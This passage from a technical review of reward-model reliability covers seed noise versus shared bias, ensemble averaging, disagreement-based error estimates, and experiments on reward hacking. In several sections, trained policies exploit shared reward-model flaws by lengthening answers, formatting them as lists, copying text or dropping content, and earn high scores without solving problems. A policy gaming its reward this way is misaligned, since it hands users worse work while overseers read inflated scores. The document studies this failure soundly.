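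Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, studied why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. They trained 20 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then extracted the main patterns, or features, in each network's last layer and matched them across networks. The more photographs contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Pairs of networks that shared many features consistently made many of the same mistakes, while the overlap in mistakes varied much more among pairs that shared few features.

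To explain this, they propose a simple model in which a network guesses when it recognizes none of the useful features in an image, and networks that share features tend to make the same guess. Similarly, if copies of a preference model can't detect an arithmetic error, they could all judge by length instead and choose the same wrong answer.

### Shared bias and seed noise

Scores have a similar division between shared and separate errors. For a given pair of responses, the right score gap is the one that the Bradley–Terry formula converts into the actual share of people who prefer the first response. A copy's gap differs from the right one by b + ε. The bias b is the average error over all seeds, and the noise ε changes with the seed, averages zero and has standard deviation σ. Squaring b + ε and averaging over seeds gives

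expected squared error of one copy = b² + σ²

because the cross term, 2bε, averages zero. If the team averages the gaps from n copies, the noise partly cancels but the bias does not:

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

Suppose 40% of people would choose the longer of two responses. The correct gap, long minus short, is about −0.4. If the copies have an average gap of +0.4, they predict that about 60% of people would choose the long response, and the bias is 0.8. With a seed standard deviation of 0.2, the expected squared error is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for one copy and 0.64 + 0.008 = 0.648 for the average of five. Averaging more copies cannot reduce the expected squared error below 0.64.

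Averaging also makes the wrong choice more likely in this example. A single copy favours the short response only if its gap falls more than two standard deviations below the mean, which happens with about 2% of seeds if the noise is normally distributed. The average of five copies has a standard deviation of 0.09, so it would favour the short response about four times in a million.

If the two figures were reversed, with a bias of 0.2 and a seed standard deviation of 0.8, one copy would again have an expected squared error of 0.68, but the average of five would have only 0.168. Ensembles can therefore help a lot when seed noise causes most of the error. A seed study can measure σ, and so how much noise there is to remove, but it can't measure b, because adding the same amount to every copy's gap would leave the spread between copies unchanged.

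What counts as bias also depends on what the team varied. If all the copies start from one pretrained model, they share any error that comes from its pretraining seed. Writing σ_P for the standard deviation across pretraining seeds and σ_F for the standard deviation across fine-tuning seeds, the expected squared error of an average of n fine-tuned copies is

b² + σ_P² + σ_F²/n

More fine-tuning runs shrink only the last term. In Yang and Park's experiment on city geometry, the pretraining seed was the larger source of variation, and a low pretraining loss did not predict good generalization. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as random selection would give. A team could therefore start from a bad model even if its pretraining loss was low.

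### What a policy learns from an average of copies

Developers sometimes train a policy on the average score of several reward models, hoping that their errors will cancel. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove when this works. They start from the standard training objective, the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact form:

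new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(score/λ)

The symbol ∝ means that the new probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the reward model overrates one response by 0.8, the odds of that response against an accurately scored one are e^(0.8/λ) times what they should be. That factor is about 5 when λ is 0.5 and about 3,000 when λ is 0.1, so the same scoring error does far more damage when the KL penalty is weaker.

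Their Theorem 3 concerns an ensemble of n reward models, each drawn independently from a distribution, such as the models a training procedure returns with different seeds. The policy is the best one for the average of these models. As n grows, its expected true reward approaches that of the policy trained on the average over the whole distribution. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

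The proof relies on a bound showing that if two reward models give similar scores to the starting model's responses, the policies they produce have similar true reward. An average of n reward models typically differs from the average over the whole distribution by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the policies' true rewards converge at the same rate.

The ensemble leads to the right policy if the average over all seeds equals the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it leads to the policy that is best for the biased score. With a seed standard deviation of 0.2, a bias of 0.8 and λ = 0.1, one standard deviation of noise multiplies a response's odds by about 7 with one model, 2.4 with five and 1.2 with a hundred. The bias multiplies them by about 3,000 whatever the ensemble's size.

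The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that training finds the best possible policy. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of that policy, while best-of-n selection came close. The experiments did not test ensembles. The bound gives little practical guidance on how many copies are enough, because its worst-case constant can be as large as 5 billion when scores lie between −1 and 1 and λ is 0.1. The point about bias still holds, since the theorem gives the limit that a perfect optimizer would reach with unlimited copies.

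### The reliability ceiling

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a measure's reliability limits its validity. Lin (2027) states in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the correlation between a measure and the standard used to check it cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A personality test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore correlate at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with even a perfectly measured standard. A preference model's reliability is the correlation between two copies' score gaps across many pairs of responses.

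The rule follows from splitting each score into a part that repeats and random noise. The noise is unrelated to the standard, so it can only weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = (correlation of the repeatable part with the standard) × √reliability

The first factor can't be more than 1, so √reliability is a ceiling. Low seed stability is strong evidence against relying on a single copy, however good the training data. Averaging copies raises the ceiling by reducing noise. The average of n copies, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so averaging five copies that each have a reliability of 0.40 gives a reliability of 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.88.

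High reliability raises the maximum possible correlation with quality but does not by itself raise the actual correlation, because the repeatable part of the scores may be something other than quality. A shared bias can even increase reliability. Suppose quality and seed noise each add a variance of 1 to the score gaps. The reliability is then 1/2 = 0.50, and the correlation with quality is 0.71. Now suppose every copy of the model also starts to reward length, which adds a variance of 3 that is unrelated to quality. The reliability rises to 4/5 = 0.80, so a seed study would show an improvement, even though the correlation with quality falls to 0.45.

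Lin makes the same point with two thermometers. One reads 98.6°F, 103.2°F and 95.1°F for the same healthy person, so it can't measure fever. The other is a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It keeps giving its maximum reading of about 107°F, which is perfectly stable, but you can tell little from it about the water's temperature. Of the schoolchildren's ratings that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, even the least reliable could have reached a correlation of 0.86 with a perfectly reliable test, but none exceeded 0.16 with the word-association test.

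Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes the same problem in tests of AI agents that use simulated customers. If the simulator misrepresents speakers of African American Vernacular English, several judges can agree perfectly on how well the agent served them and still be wrong about how it would serve real speakers. Agreement with an independent human standard is better evidence because that standard doesn't come from the simulator. Copies of a preference model share their training comparisons just as the judges share the simulator.

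### When disagreement equals error

There is good evidence that agreement can sometimes reveal accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers and compared their answers on new images without using the labels. The two networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong. This held for photographs of objects and for house numbers, even when the networks had learned from the same images and differed only in their seeds. The disagreement rate also tracked small differences in error between network designs.

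The table gives their results for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 100 networks in each row.

| What differed between the copies | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Copies trained on the same images agreed slightly too often, so their disagreement rate understated their error by about 3 percentage points. Across network designs, their error was usually 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate. An estimate of 30% for an actual error of 34% is still useful if labels are expensive.

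Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. Here the ensemble's stated probability for an answer is the share of copies that choose it. Take all the comparisons on which a share p of the copies choose response A. The ensemble is calibrated if A is the right answer in a share p of those cases. Then

chance that two copies disagree = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

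chance that one copy is wrong = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

In the first line, one copy picks A and the other picks B, or the reverse. In the second, A is right and the copy picks B, or B is right and the copy picks A. If 80% of the copies choose A, the chance that two copies disagree and the chance that one copy is wrong are both 32%. The two chances are equal for every value of p, so they are also equal on average over the whole set of comparisons. They can be equal over the whole set without being equal for each comparison, because comparisons with too much disagreement can offset those with too little.

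If an ensemble is calibrated, its average error equals its disagreement rate. The equation for two copies then implies that both are wrong exactly half as often as they disagree. A calibrated ensemble with 6% disagreement has an average error of 6%, and two copies are both wrong on 3% of comparisons. The ensemble in the example where both copies were wrong on 25% could not have been calibrated. Calibration also requires the copies to be right whenever they all agree, so assuming calibration means assuming that no error is common to every copy.

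### Why calibration needs labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The disagreement rate is the ensemble's prediction of its own error, and calibration implies that this prediction matches the actual error. Checking calibration requires labels from the same kind of data, and a team that has those labels can use them to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the reply, though they thought calibration was a reasonable assumption when the new data resembled the training data.

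Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration was stable enough to assume. They trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on familiar images and on a second set that included images from another source. Calibration worsened on both sets as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more. It was also worse overall on the second set, so labels from the familiar images would have overstated how well calibrated the classifiers were on the new data.

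The experiment also partly supports the original finding. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off even as calibration worsened. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the pattern is real but that measured calibration doesn't explain it. Comparing disagreement rates may therefore help a team decide which data to label first, even if the rates are poor estimates of error.

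On shifted data, disagreement between networks does not always match their error. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of styles. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A team with only unlabelled pictures could not have known in advance which combinations would fail.

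The equality can also fail without any shift. Jiang, Baek and Kolter, who had all worked on the original paper, sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were and divided them into five equal groups. Within each group, agreement between networks exceeded accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the worst group, the networks agreed on 69% of images but were right on only 59%. The researchers now describe calibration as a strong assumption and suggest that the equality depends on how common and rare features are distributed in the data. A team can't easily check that distribution for a set of preference comparisons.

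Most of these networks learned from scratch over many passes through the data, whereas preference models start from a pretrained language model and are trained little further. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines this kind of light fine-tuning. On four sets of reading questions drawn from new sources, estimates of performance taken directly from agreement were off by 23% to 27% of the true value. On two sets of sentence pairs, they were off by less than 3%. The error depended heavily on the task, so good results on one task are little reason to trust the method on another.

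The paper recommends a different method that uses some labels. It measures how agreement between models changes from familiar data to new data, fits a line to that relationship, and applies the line to the models' known accuracy on the familiar data to estimate their accuracy on the new data. On the reading questions, this reduced the error to about 2–7%. But accuracy does not always change in step with agreement, as one set of medical images from different laboratories showed. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* warns against using the method as the only check on new data.

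The accuracy of the method's estimates also depended on what varied between copies. When copies differed only in the order of the data or the subset of data they saw, they agreed too much on new inputs, and the estimates were worse. Giving each copy different random starting weights in the final layer made their errors more varied. On questions about Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by 6% with random final layers, 10% with different data orders and 16% with different subsets. A team that varies the seed but starts every copy with the same scoring layer may therefore find more agreement than a full retraining would produce.

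### Agreement when people disagree

Preference data adds another problem because people often disagree about which response is better. Suppose 77% of people choose response A and 23% choose response B. A good preference model should score A higher, so five good models trained with different seeds will all pick A. Their disagreement rate is zero, yet their choice differs from 23% of individual labels. If we treat their unanimous vote as the probability that a person prefers A, we get 100%, which is 23 percentage points too high.

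The votes would be calibrated only if 23% of the copies picked the response that most people reject. Making each copy better at identifying the majority choice would therefore make the votes less calibrated. The disagreement rate between copies would approach zero, while the error against individual labels would approach the share of people in the minority.

Caban cites agreement rates of 72% to 77% among the contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. If two annotators choosing independently agree on 75% of comparisons, even a model that always predicts the majority choice will differ from individual choices 15% to 25% of the time. The figure is 15% if every comparison splits people about 85 to 15, and 25% if people are unanimous on half the comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. The disagreement rate between identical copies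 of this model would be zero despite these differences.

These mismatches are unavoidable errors if the target is each annotator's next choice, but not if the target is the majority's judgment. A team comparing a disagreement rate with a label error rate therefore needs to choose one of these targets.

Using the model's predicted probabilities instead of its votes avoids the problem with unanimity. Jiang and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any model that gives probabilities, including a single network. If a preference model gives A a 77% chance, two choices drawn at random from that prediction will differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. If 77% of people really choose A, a choice drawn from the prediction will also differ from a randomly chosen person's 35% of the time. The equality then holds without a second seed, but it depends entirely on whether the predicted probabilities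 match people's choices, which we need human labels to check.

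## An experiment on reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 225 reward models to measure how much the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed matter, and to test whether combining models with different seeds prevents reward hacking. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they often picked different responses from the same policy. Averaging their scores worked better than relying on one model, but it did not remove the errors that most or all of the models shared.

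### Twenty-five models for each task and size

The experiment used T5, a family of language models from Google. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each size and task. In 50 of the 300 possible pairs of these models, both models come from the same pretrained copy and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. In the other 250, the pretraining seed differs. Comparing the two groups shows how much the pretraining seed adds to the differences between reward models.

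Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of an assistant's replies in a conversation. In the third task, factuality, the reward models learned from labelled examples whether one text supports another, and then scored how well a summary of a news article matched the article. These models classify single texts, so the problem of arbitrary constants in the scores does not affect them.

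A 770-million-parameter T5 model wrote the summaries, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote the dialogue replies. Eisenstein and colleagues first fine-tuned both on examples of good responses, then measured every later improvement against these starting policies. Most of those measurements come from an evaluator, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the other reward models.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

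The table gives the average held-out accuracy of the 25 models in each group, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Reward models | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 65.8% (0.3) | 66.7% (0.7) | 86.7% (0.9) |
| 770 million parameters | 69.3% (0.7) | 68.5% (0.4) | 88.3% (1.2) |
| 3 billion parameters | 71.4% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.6) | 91.3% (0.5) |
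| Larger evaluator (one model) | 79.5% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

The training procedure was very stable by these standard deviations, yet the smallest models got a third of the summary comparisons wrong with almost any seed. Some of that error is unavoidable because annotators disagree with one another. But the larger evaluator matched 79.5% of the labels, so about 14 percentage points of the smallest models' error was avoidable.

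The models probably had many errors in common. When two of the smallest models compared a pair of the policy's own summaries, they made different choices 19% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed and 10% of the time if they started from the same pretrained copy. Their average error on the labelled comparisons was 34.2%. If they disagreed equally often on those comparisons, the equation for two copies implies that both were wrong on about 25% of them with different pretraining seeds, and on about 29% with the same pretrained copy.

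Disagreement grew when the models had more responses to choose from. The summary and dialogue tasks tested this with 16 responses to the same prompt. Depending on the task and the size of the models, two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same response 39% to 45% of the time, and two from the same pretrained copy did so 55% to 70% of the time. Random choices would match 6% of the time. With 64 summaries to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter models chose the same one 26% of the time when their pretraining seeds differed and 43% of the time when they came from the same pretrained copy.

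It may not matter if two models choose different responses out of 16, since the best few could be almost equally good. So Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the scores that different models gave to the winning response. For the 3-billion-parameter models, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The model that selected the best of 64 summaries gave it 2.88, models that shared its pretrained copy gave it 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. The apparent gain over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when other models from the same pretrained copy scored the winner, and 76% as large when models with other pretraining seeds did.

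Some shrinkage is inevitable, because picking the highest score favours responses that the model happens to overrate. The two percentages differ because models from the same pretrained copy tend to overrate the same responses. A team that checked its reward model only against copies with new fine-tuning seeds would therefore overestimate how good the selected responses were. The gap remained in larger models with 220 million parameters, where the corresponding figures were 94% and 80%.

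If the scores for one prompt's responses are roughly normally distributed, these percentages imply that about 76% of the variance in the largest models' scores is common to every seed, 13% depends on the pretraining seed and 11% on the fine-tuning seed. The common 76% includes both real differences in quality and shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a group of models' scores are not enough to separate the two without outside evidence or further assumptions.

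Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement between the reward models during reinforcement learning on the Reddit task. Every 2,000 training steps, the policy wrote five summaries of each test post, and the reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation between models fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall may have occurred because the policy's summaries became more alike, which would bring their scores closer together and let small differences between models reorder them. Still, the policy had moved towards responses that scored well under the reward model used to train it, and the other models no longer ranked those responses the same way.

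### How much ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models to test how much averaging helps. The models in a fine-tuning ensemble all came from one pretrained copy, while those in a pretraining ensemble each came from a different one. The next table shows the results for best-of-n selection by average score, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue replies. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy.

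| Task and model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

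The pretraining ensemble did best in every row. On summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds did about as well as one model with 3 billion parameters. The method of combining scores made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation, but the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

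Reinforcement learning moves a policy further than best-of-n selection does, so it gives more opportunity for reward hacking. The following table shows the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries after training with four strengths of the KL penalty. The ensembles again average their members' scores.

| Penalty λ | Single, 220 million | Fine-tuning ensemble, 220 million | Pretraining ensemble, 220 million | Single, 770 million | Fine-tuning ensemble, 770 million | Pretraining ensemble, 770 million |
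|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the evaluator's score rises at first. With 220-million-parameter reward models, the score then falls in all three columns, which is overoptimization. The fall is smaller for the pretraining ensemble. With 770 million parameters, the score falls at the weakest penalty for single models and fine-tuning ensembles but is still rising for the pretraining ensemble.

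Different pretraining seeds did not always give an advantage. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty on this task, both kinds of ensemble scored about 2.4 when they used the mean, compared with 1.7 for a single model. On the factuality task, ensembles helped only a little, and it made almost no difference which seed varied.

The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it could easily have failed to detect mistakes that came from those comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some tests with a large version of PaLM 2 that had not been trained on the preference data. They gave it pairs of responses in both orders, asked eight times for each order, and took the majority answer. Under best-of-n selection, single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both preference tasks. Pretraining ensembles beat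 fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, but the difference on dialogue was not significant.

After reinforcement learning, evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with T5. Win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as the policies moved further from their starting points. A policy can therefore look too good when the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model, even if the evaluator is larger and more accurate.

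### Five flaws that survived averaging

Averaging the reward models' scores can correct an error made by one model, but not an error they all share. In the dialogue experiments, one model gave a high score to an off-topic reply, and the other models' lower scores brought the average down. All the models gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question, so its average was high too.

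Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for the second kind of error across whole policies. They identified five ways trained policies' outputs had moved far from both the starting policy and the training data. For each one, they compared a policy trained on a pretraining ensemble with policies trained on its individual members, all with 770 million parameters, and found that averaging did not prevent any of the five.

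The first flaw is a rise in the share of dialogue answers formatted as lists, from about 8% to about half. The rise was this large for the ensemble and for three of its five members, but not for the other two. Averaging the reward models therefore did not prevent this flaw in the policy.

On the Reddit task, average summary length doubled under the ensemble, although people had preferred summaries only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The longest overlap between post and summary, measured in characters, also doubled. Training greatly amplified a slight tendency in the preference data to favour copying. But because the summaries were twice as long, the overlap may have made up about the same share of each one as before.

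The remaining flaws appeared when the policy was trained for factuality. Its summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whichever member of the ensemble was used. The reward models may have been right about factuality, since a short summary with no figures contains little that could be false. But the reward didn't account for how much information a summary gave, which also matters to readers. All 25 models had the same incomplete target, so retraining them could not have fixed this. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles helped so little on this task because the policy could get a high score so easily this way.

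### Why the models failed together

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared flaws to extrapolation. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward producing such inputs, and all the reward models may extend the same trend to them.

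Suppose, for example, that five reward models add 0.20, 0.225, 0.25, 0.275 and 0.30 points for every extra 20 words. If typical training responses differ by about 20 words, length changes the score gap by at most 0.3, and other features usually decide the comparison. But a policy that learns to write 200 extra words gains between 2 and 3 points from every model. Even if the developer subtracts the standard deviation across models from the mean score, the extra words still add about 2.1 points.

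Theorem 3 of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that training with more seeds would not bring the average bonus closer to zero. They also warn that models fine-tuned from one base model may "herd" towards the same flawed preferences. The experiment supports this warning, since fine-tuning ensembles usually did worse than ensembles with separate pretraining runs. But it also shows that five separate pretraining runs may not be enough to prevent herding. Those runs used the same architecture and text corpus, and the resulting reward models were trained on the same labels.

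### Small models and automatic judges

The experiment's reward models were small by current standards. On the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (2025), the leading model had 8 billion parameters and several others had about 70 billion. The policies in the experiment were also small, and only models judged their outputs. The prompted PaLM 2 evaluator was not directly exposed to the preference data, but it could still share biases with the T5 models, such as favoring a certain style. The win rates are therefore better evidence about how the methods compare than about how often people would prefer the results.

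Changing the pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text, so the experiment does not show which of them made the models differ. It also used only five pretrained copies at each size, so it could have missed rare outcomes.

Indirect evidence suggests that the pretrained model still matters at larger sizes. In *RewardBench 2*'s tests, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did better at mathematics than reward models ten times as large built on Llama 3.1. Qwen and Llama differ in much more than a seed, though, so this does not show how far two pretraining runs of the same model would diverge. Newer reward models are also not always stable under fine-tuning. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained one with five seeds and found that a score on *RewardBench 2* varied by 0.072, which it links to difficulty distinguishing subtly different responses.

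### Later tests on larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of pretraining seeds using larger reward models, probably because pretraining a modern language model multiple times is expensive. Several later experiments have tested other parts of the result.

The closest experiment is by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained four reward models at each of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, changing only the fine-tuning seed, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. A separate 8-billion-parameter model replaced human annotators, both to label the training comparisons and to measure the policy's true quality. Ensembles did not solve overoptimization. When the ensemble lowered the score for disagreement among its members, the policy produced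 answers close to the maximum length, much as it did with a single reward model. When the ensemble used the lowest of the four scores, the answers were shorter. The ensembles were baselines for the method Dai and colleagues were proposing, so the researchers had less reason to tune the ensembles carefully.

Their results also support the extrapolation explanation. They divided a policy's responses according to whether every word, given the words before it, was reasonably likely under the reward model's training data. On responses that passed this test, the reward model agreed with the 8-billion-parameter judge on 72% to 76% of comparisons in three runs. On the others, it agreed on 58% to 62%, not far above chance. The share of responses that failed the test grew as training continued.

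*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) also found significant improvements from ensembles built on larger language models. It trained groups of small reward models on the internal representations of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The gains were smaller when fewer than 5% of the training labels were wrong. This fits the distinction between noise and bias, since cleaner labels leave less random error for averaging to remove.

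Using models from different developers should reduce shared error more than changing a seed does, but the gains have been modest. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluator models from three families to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The average of all five chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single evaluator typically did, although 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Averaging also reduced how much the winning answers were overrated. In a related test, they estimated that averaging four evaluators reduced error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. That estimate used another model as the standard of quality, and any random error in that standard would make the evaluators' errors look more alike than they were.

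A policy can still learn to exploit such a mixed group. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgment of four language models from different developers (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). These models answered a question about each solution and had not trained on a common set of preference comparisons. The reward became smoother than with one evaluator, but the policy found strategies that earned high scores across the evaluators without solving the problem.

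Reward models' preference for longer responses has persisted too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites studies, from the first applications of human feedback to language models up to 2026, in which reward models' scores rose with response length independently of content quality.

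## Errors that every seed shares, and how to find them

Copies of a preference model that differ only in their seeds share a base model, a set of comparisons and a training method, and any of these can give every copy the same error. Averaging the copies cannot remove a shared error, as the five flaws in Eisenstein and colleagues' policies showed. To find shared errors, a team has to change something the copies share, or compare the model's choices with people's on pairs of responses that isolate one possible fault.

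### The base model

Some of what a language model learns in pretraining carries over into the scores of a preference model built on it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for these effects without guessing in advance what they would be. It used each of ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word or part of a word. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens and models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000, so the search covered code fragments and emoji as well as words.

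All ten models scored highly on RewardBench, but they ranked the answers very differently. One developer trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. The researchers put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They then compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

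For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, so it can't be due simply to one family giving high scores to words like "love" on every question. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect with a lot of overlap between the two groups.

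The highest-scoring answers matter most, because a policy learns to produce them. On average, five of the top ten answers from the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

The ten models also differed in size, developer and training data. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the underlying language models. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that a small Gemma and a small Llama assigned to these words before either was turned into a reward model, even in the versions that had only been pretrained.

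They also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

score = λ × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

With this formula, a token that both models almost never use can get an extreme score. If its probability is one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other, the logarithm is 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. This makes the rare token's score negligible, while a word with a probability of 10% under one model and 60% under the other gets 0.35 × ln 6 = 0.63. They compared every Gemma 2 chat model with each of seven sizes and versions of Llama 3, making 21 pairs. In every pair, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the difference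 usually grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes to remove a base model's bias

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from a Llama with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset and concluded that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference.

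That number did not hold for a third base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the 77,000 comparisons and remained after training on 106,000. A public pair of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

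The figure of 100,000 is therefore a rough guide for one pair of small models and one pair of values. Christian and colleagues also kept the seeds fixed, so their experiment does not show how much the remaining gap would vary across seeds. The evidence that the base model matters is stronger, because the same difference appears in reward models from several developers and in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

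A team can test for this kind of error by training a second preference model on the same comparisons but from a different base model. Public models may make this extra training unnecessary. Fein and colleagues included three reward models from the same training pipeline in their tests, one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two on Qwen models of different sizes, to see how biases varied with the base.

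If preference models trained from two different base models disagree on a comparison with one right answer, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the question is what share of people would choose love over freedom, both could be wrong. To find out, the team needs human judgments on a sample of the disagreements. Agreement between base models is better evidence than agreement between seeds, but it doesn't rule out a shared error, because developers pretrain on much of the same public text.

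### A preference for the base model's own writing

Reward models also tend to favour text from the language model they started from. *RewardBench 2* reports a test with 977 prompts, each answered by eight language models. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (the Allen Institute for AI's family of models developed from Llama) scored every answer, and the researchers ranked the answers to each prompt by score.

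Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own model family slightly higher than the other groups did, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers could detect this preference without knowing which answers were best. If Qwen's answers were better, every group should have ranked them higher, so quality would not explain why the Qwen-based group ranked them higher than the other groups did.

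Training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which included answers written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on another collection did. The preference for the base model's own text remained among reward models trained on the same data.

If this preference adds the same amount to every response from one policy, it does not affect which of those responses the reward model prefers, but it does affect comparisons between policies from different families. Every seed of a Llama-based reward model could then favour the Llama-based policy. Before comparing such policies, a team should score the same responses with reward models built on each family and check whether the ranking of the policies changes.

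### Features that go with people's choices

Changing the preference data can change a model's errors as much as changing its base model. *RewardBench 2* reports that the best run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on Tulu's preference data scored 75.4% on factual accuracy and 76.2% on whether answers address the question. With the Skywork collection, the scores were 62.5% and 92.3%. The two collections differ in their prompts, responses and label sources. GPT-4o labeled Tulu's data, while Skywork's labels came from several existing datasets. To isolate the effect of the raters, a team would need to have a second group label the same pairs, then train copies of the model on each set of labels.

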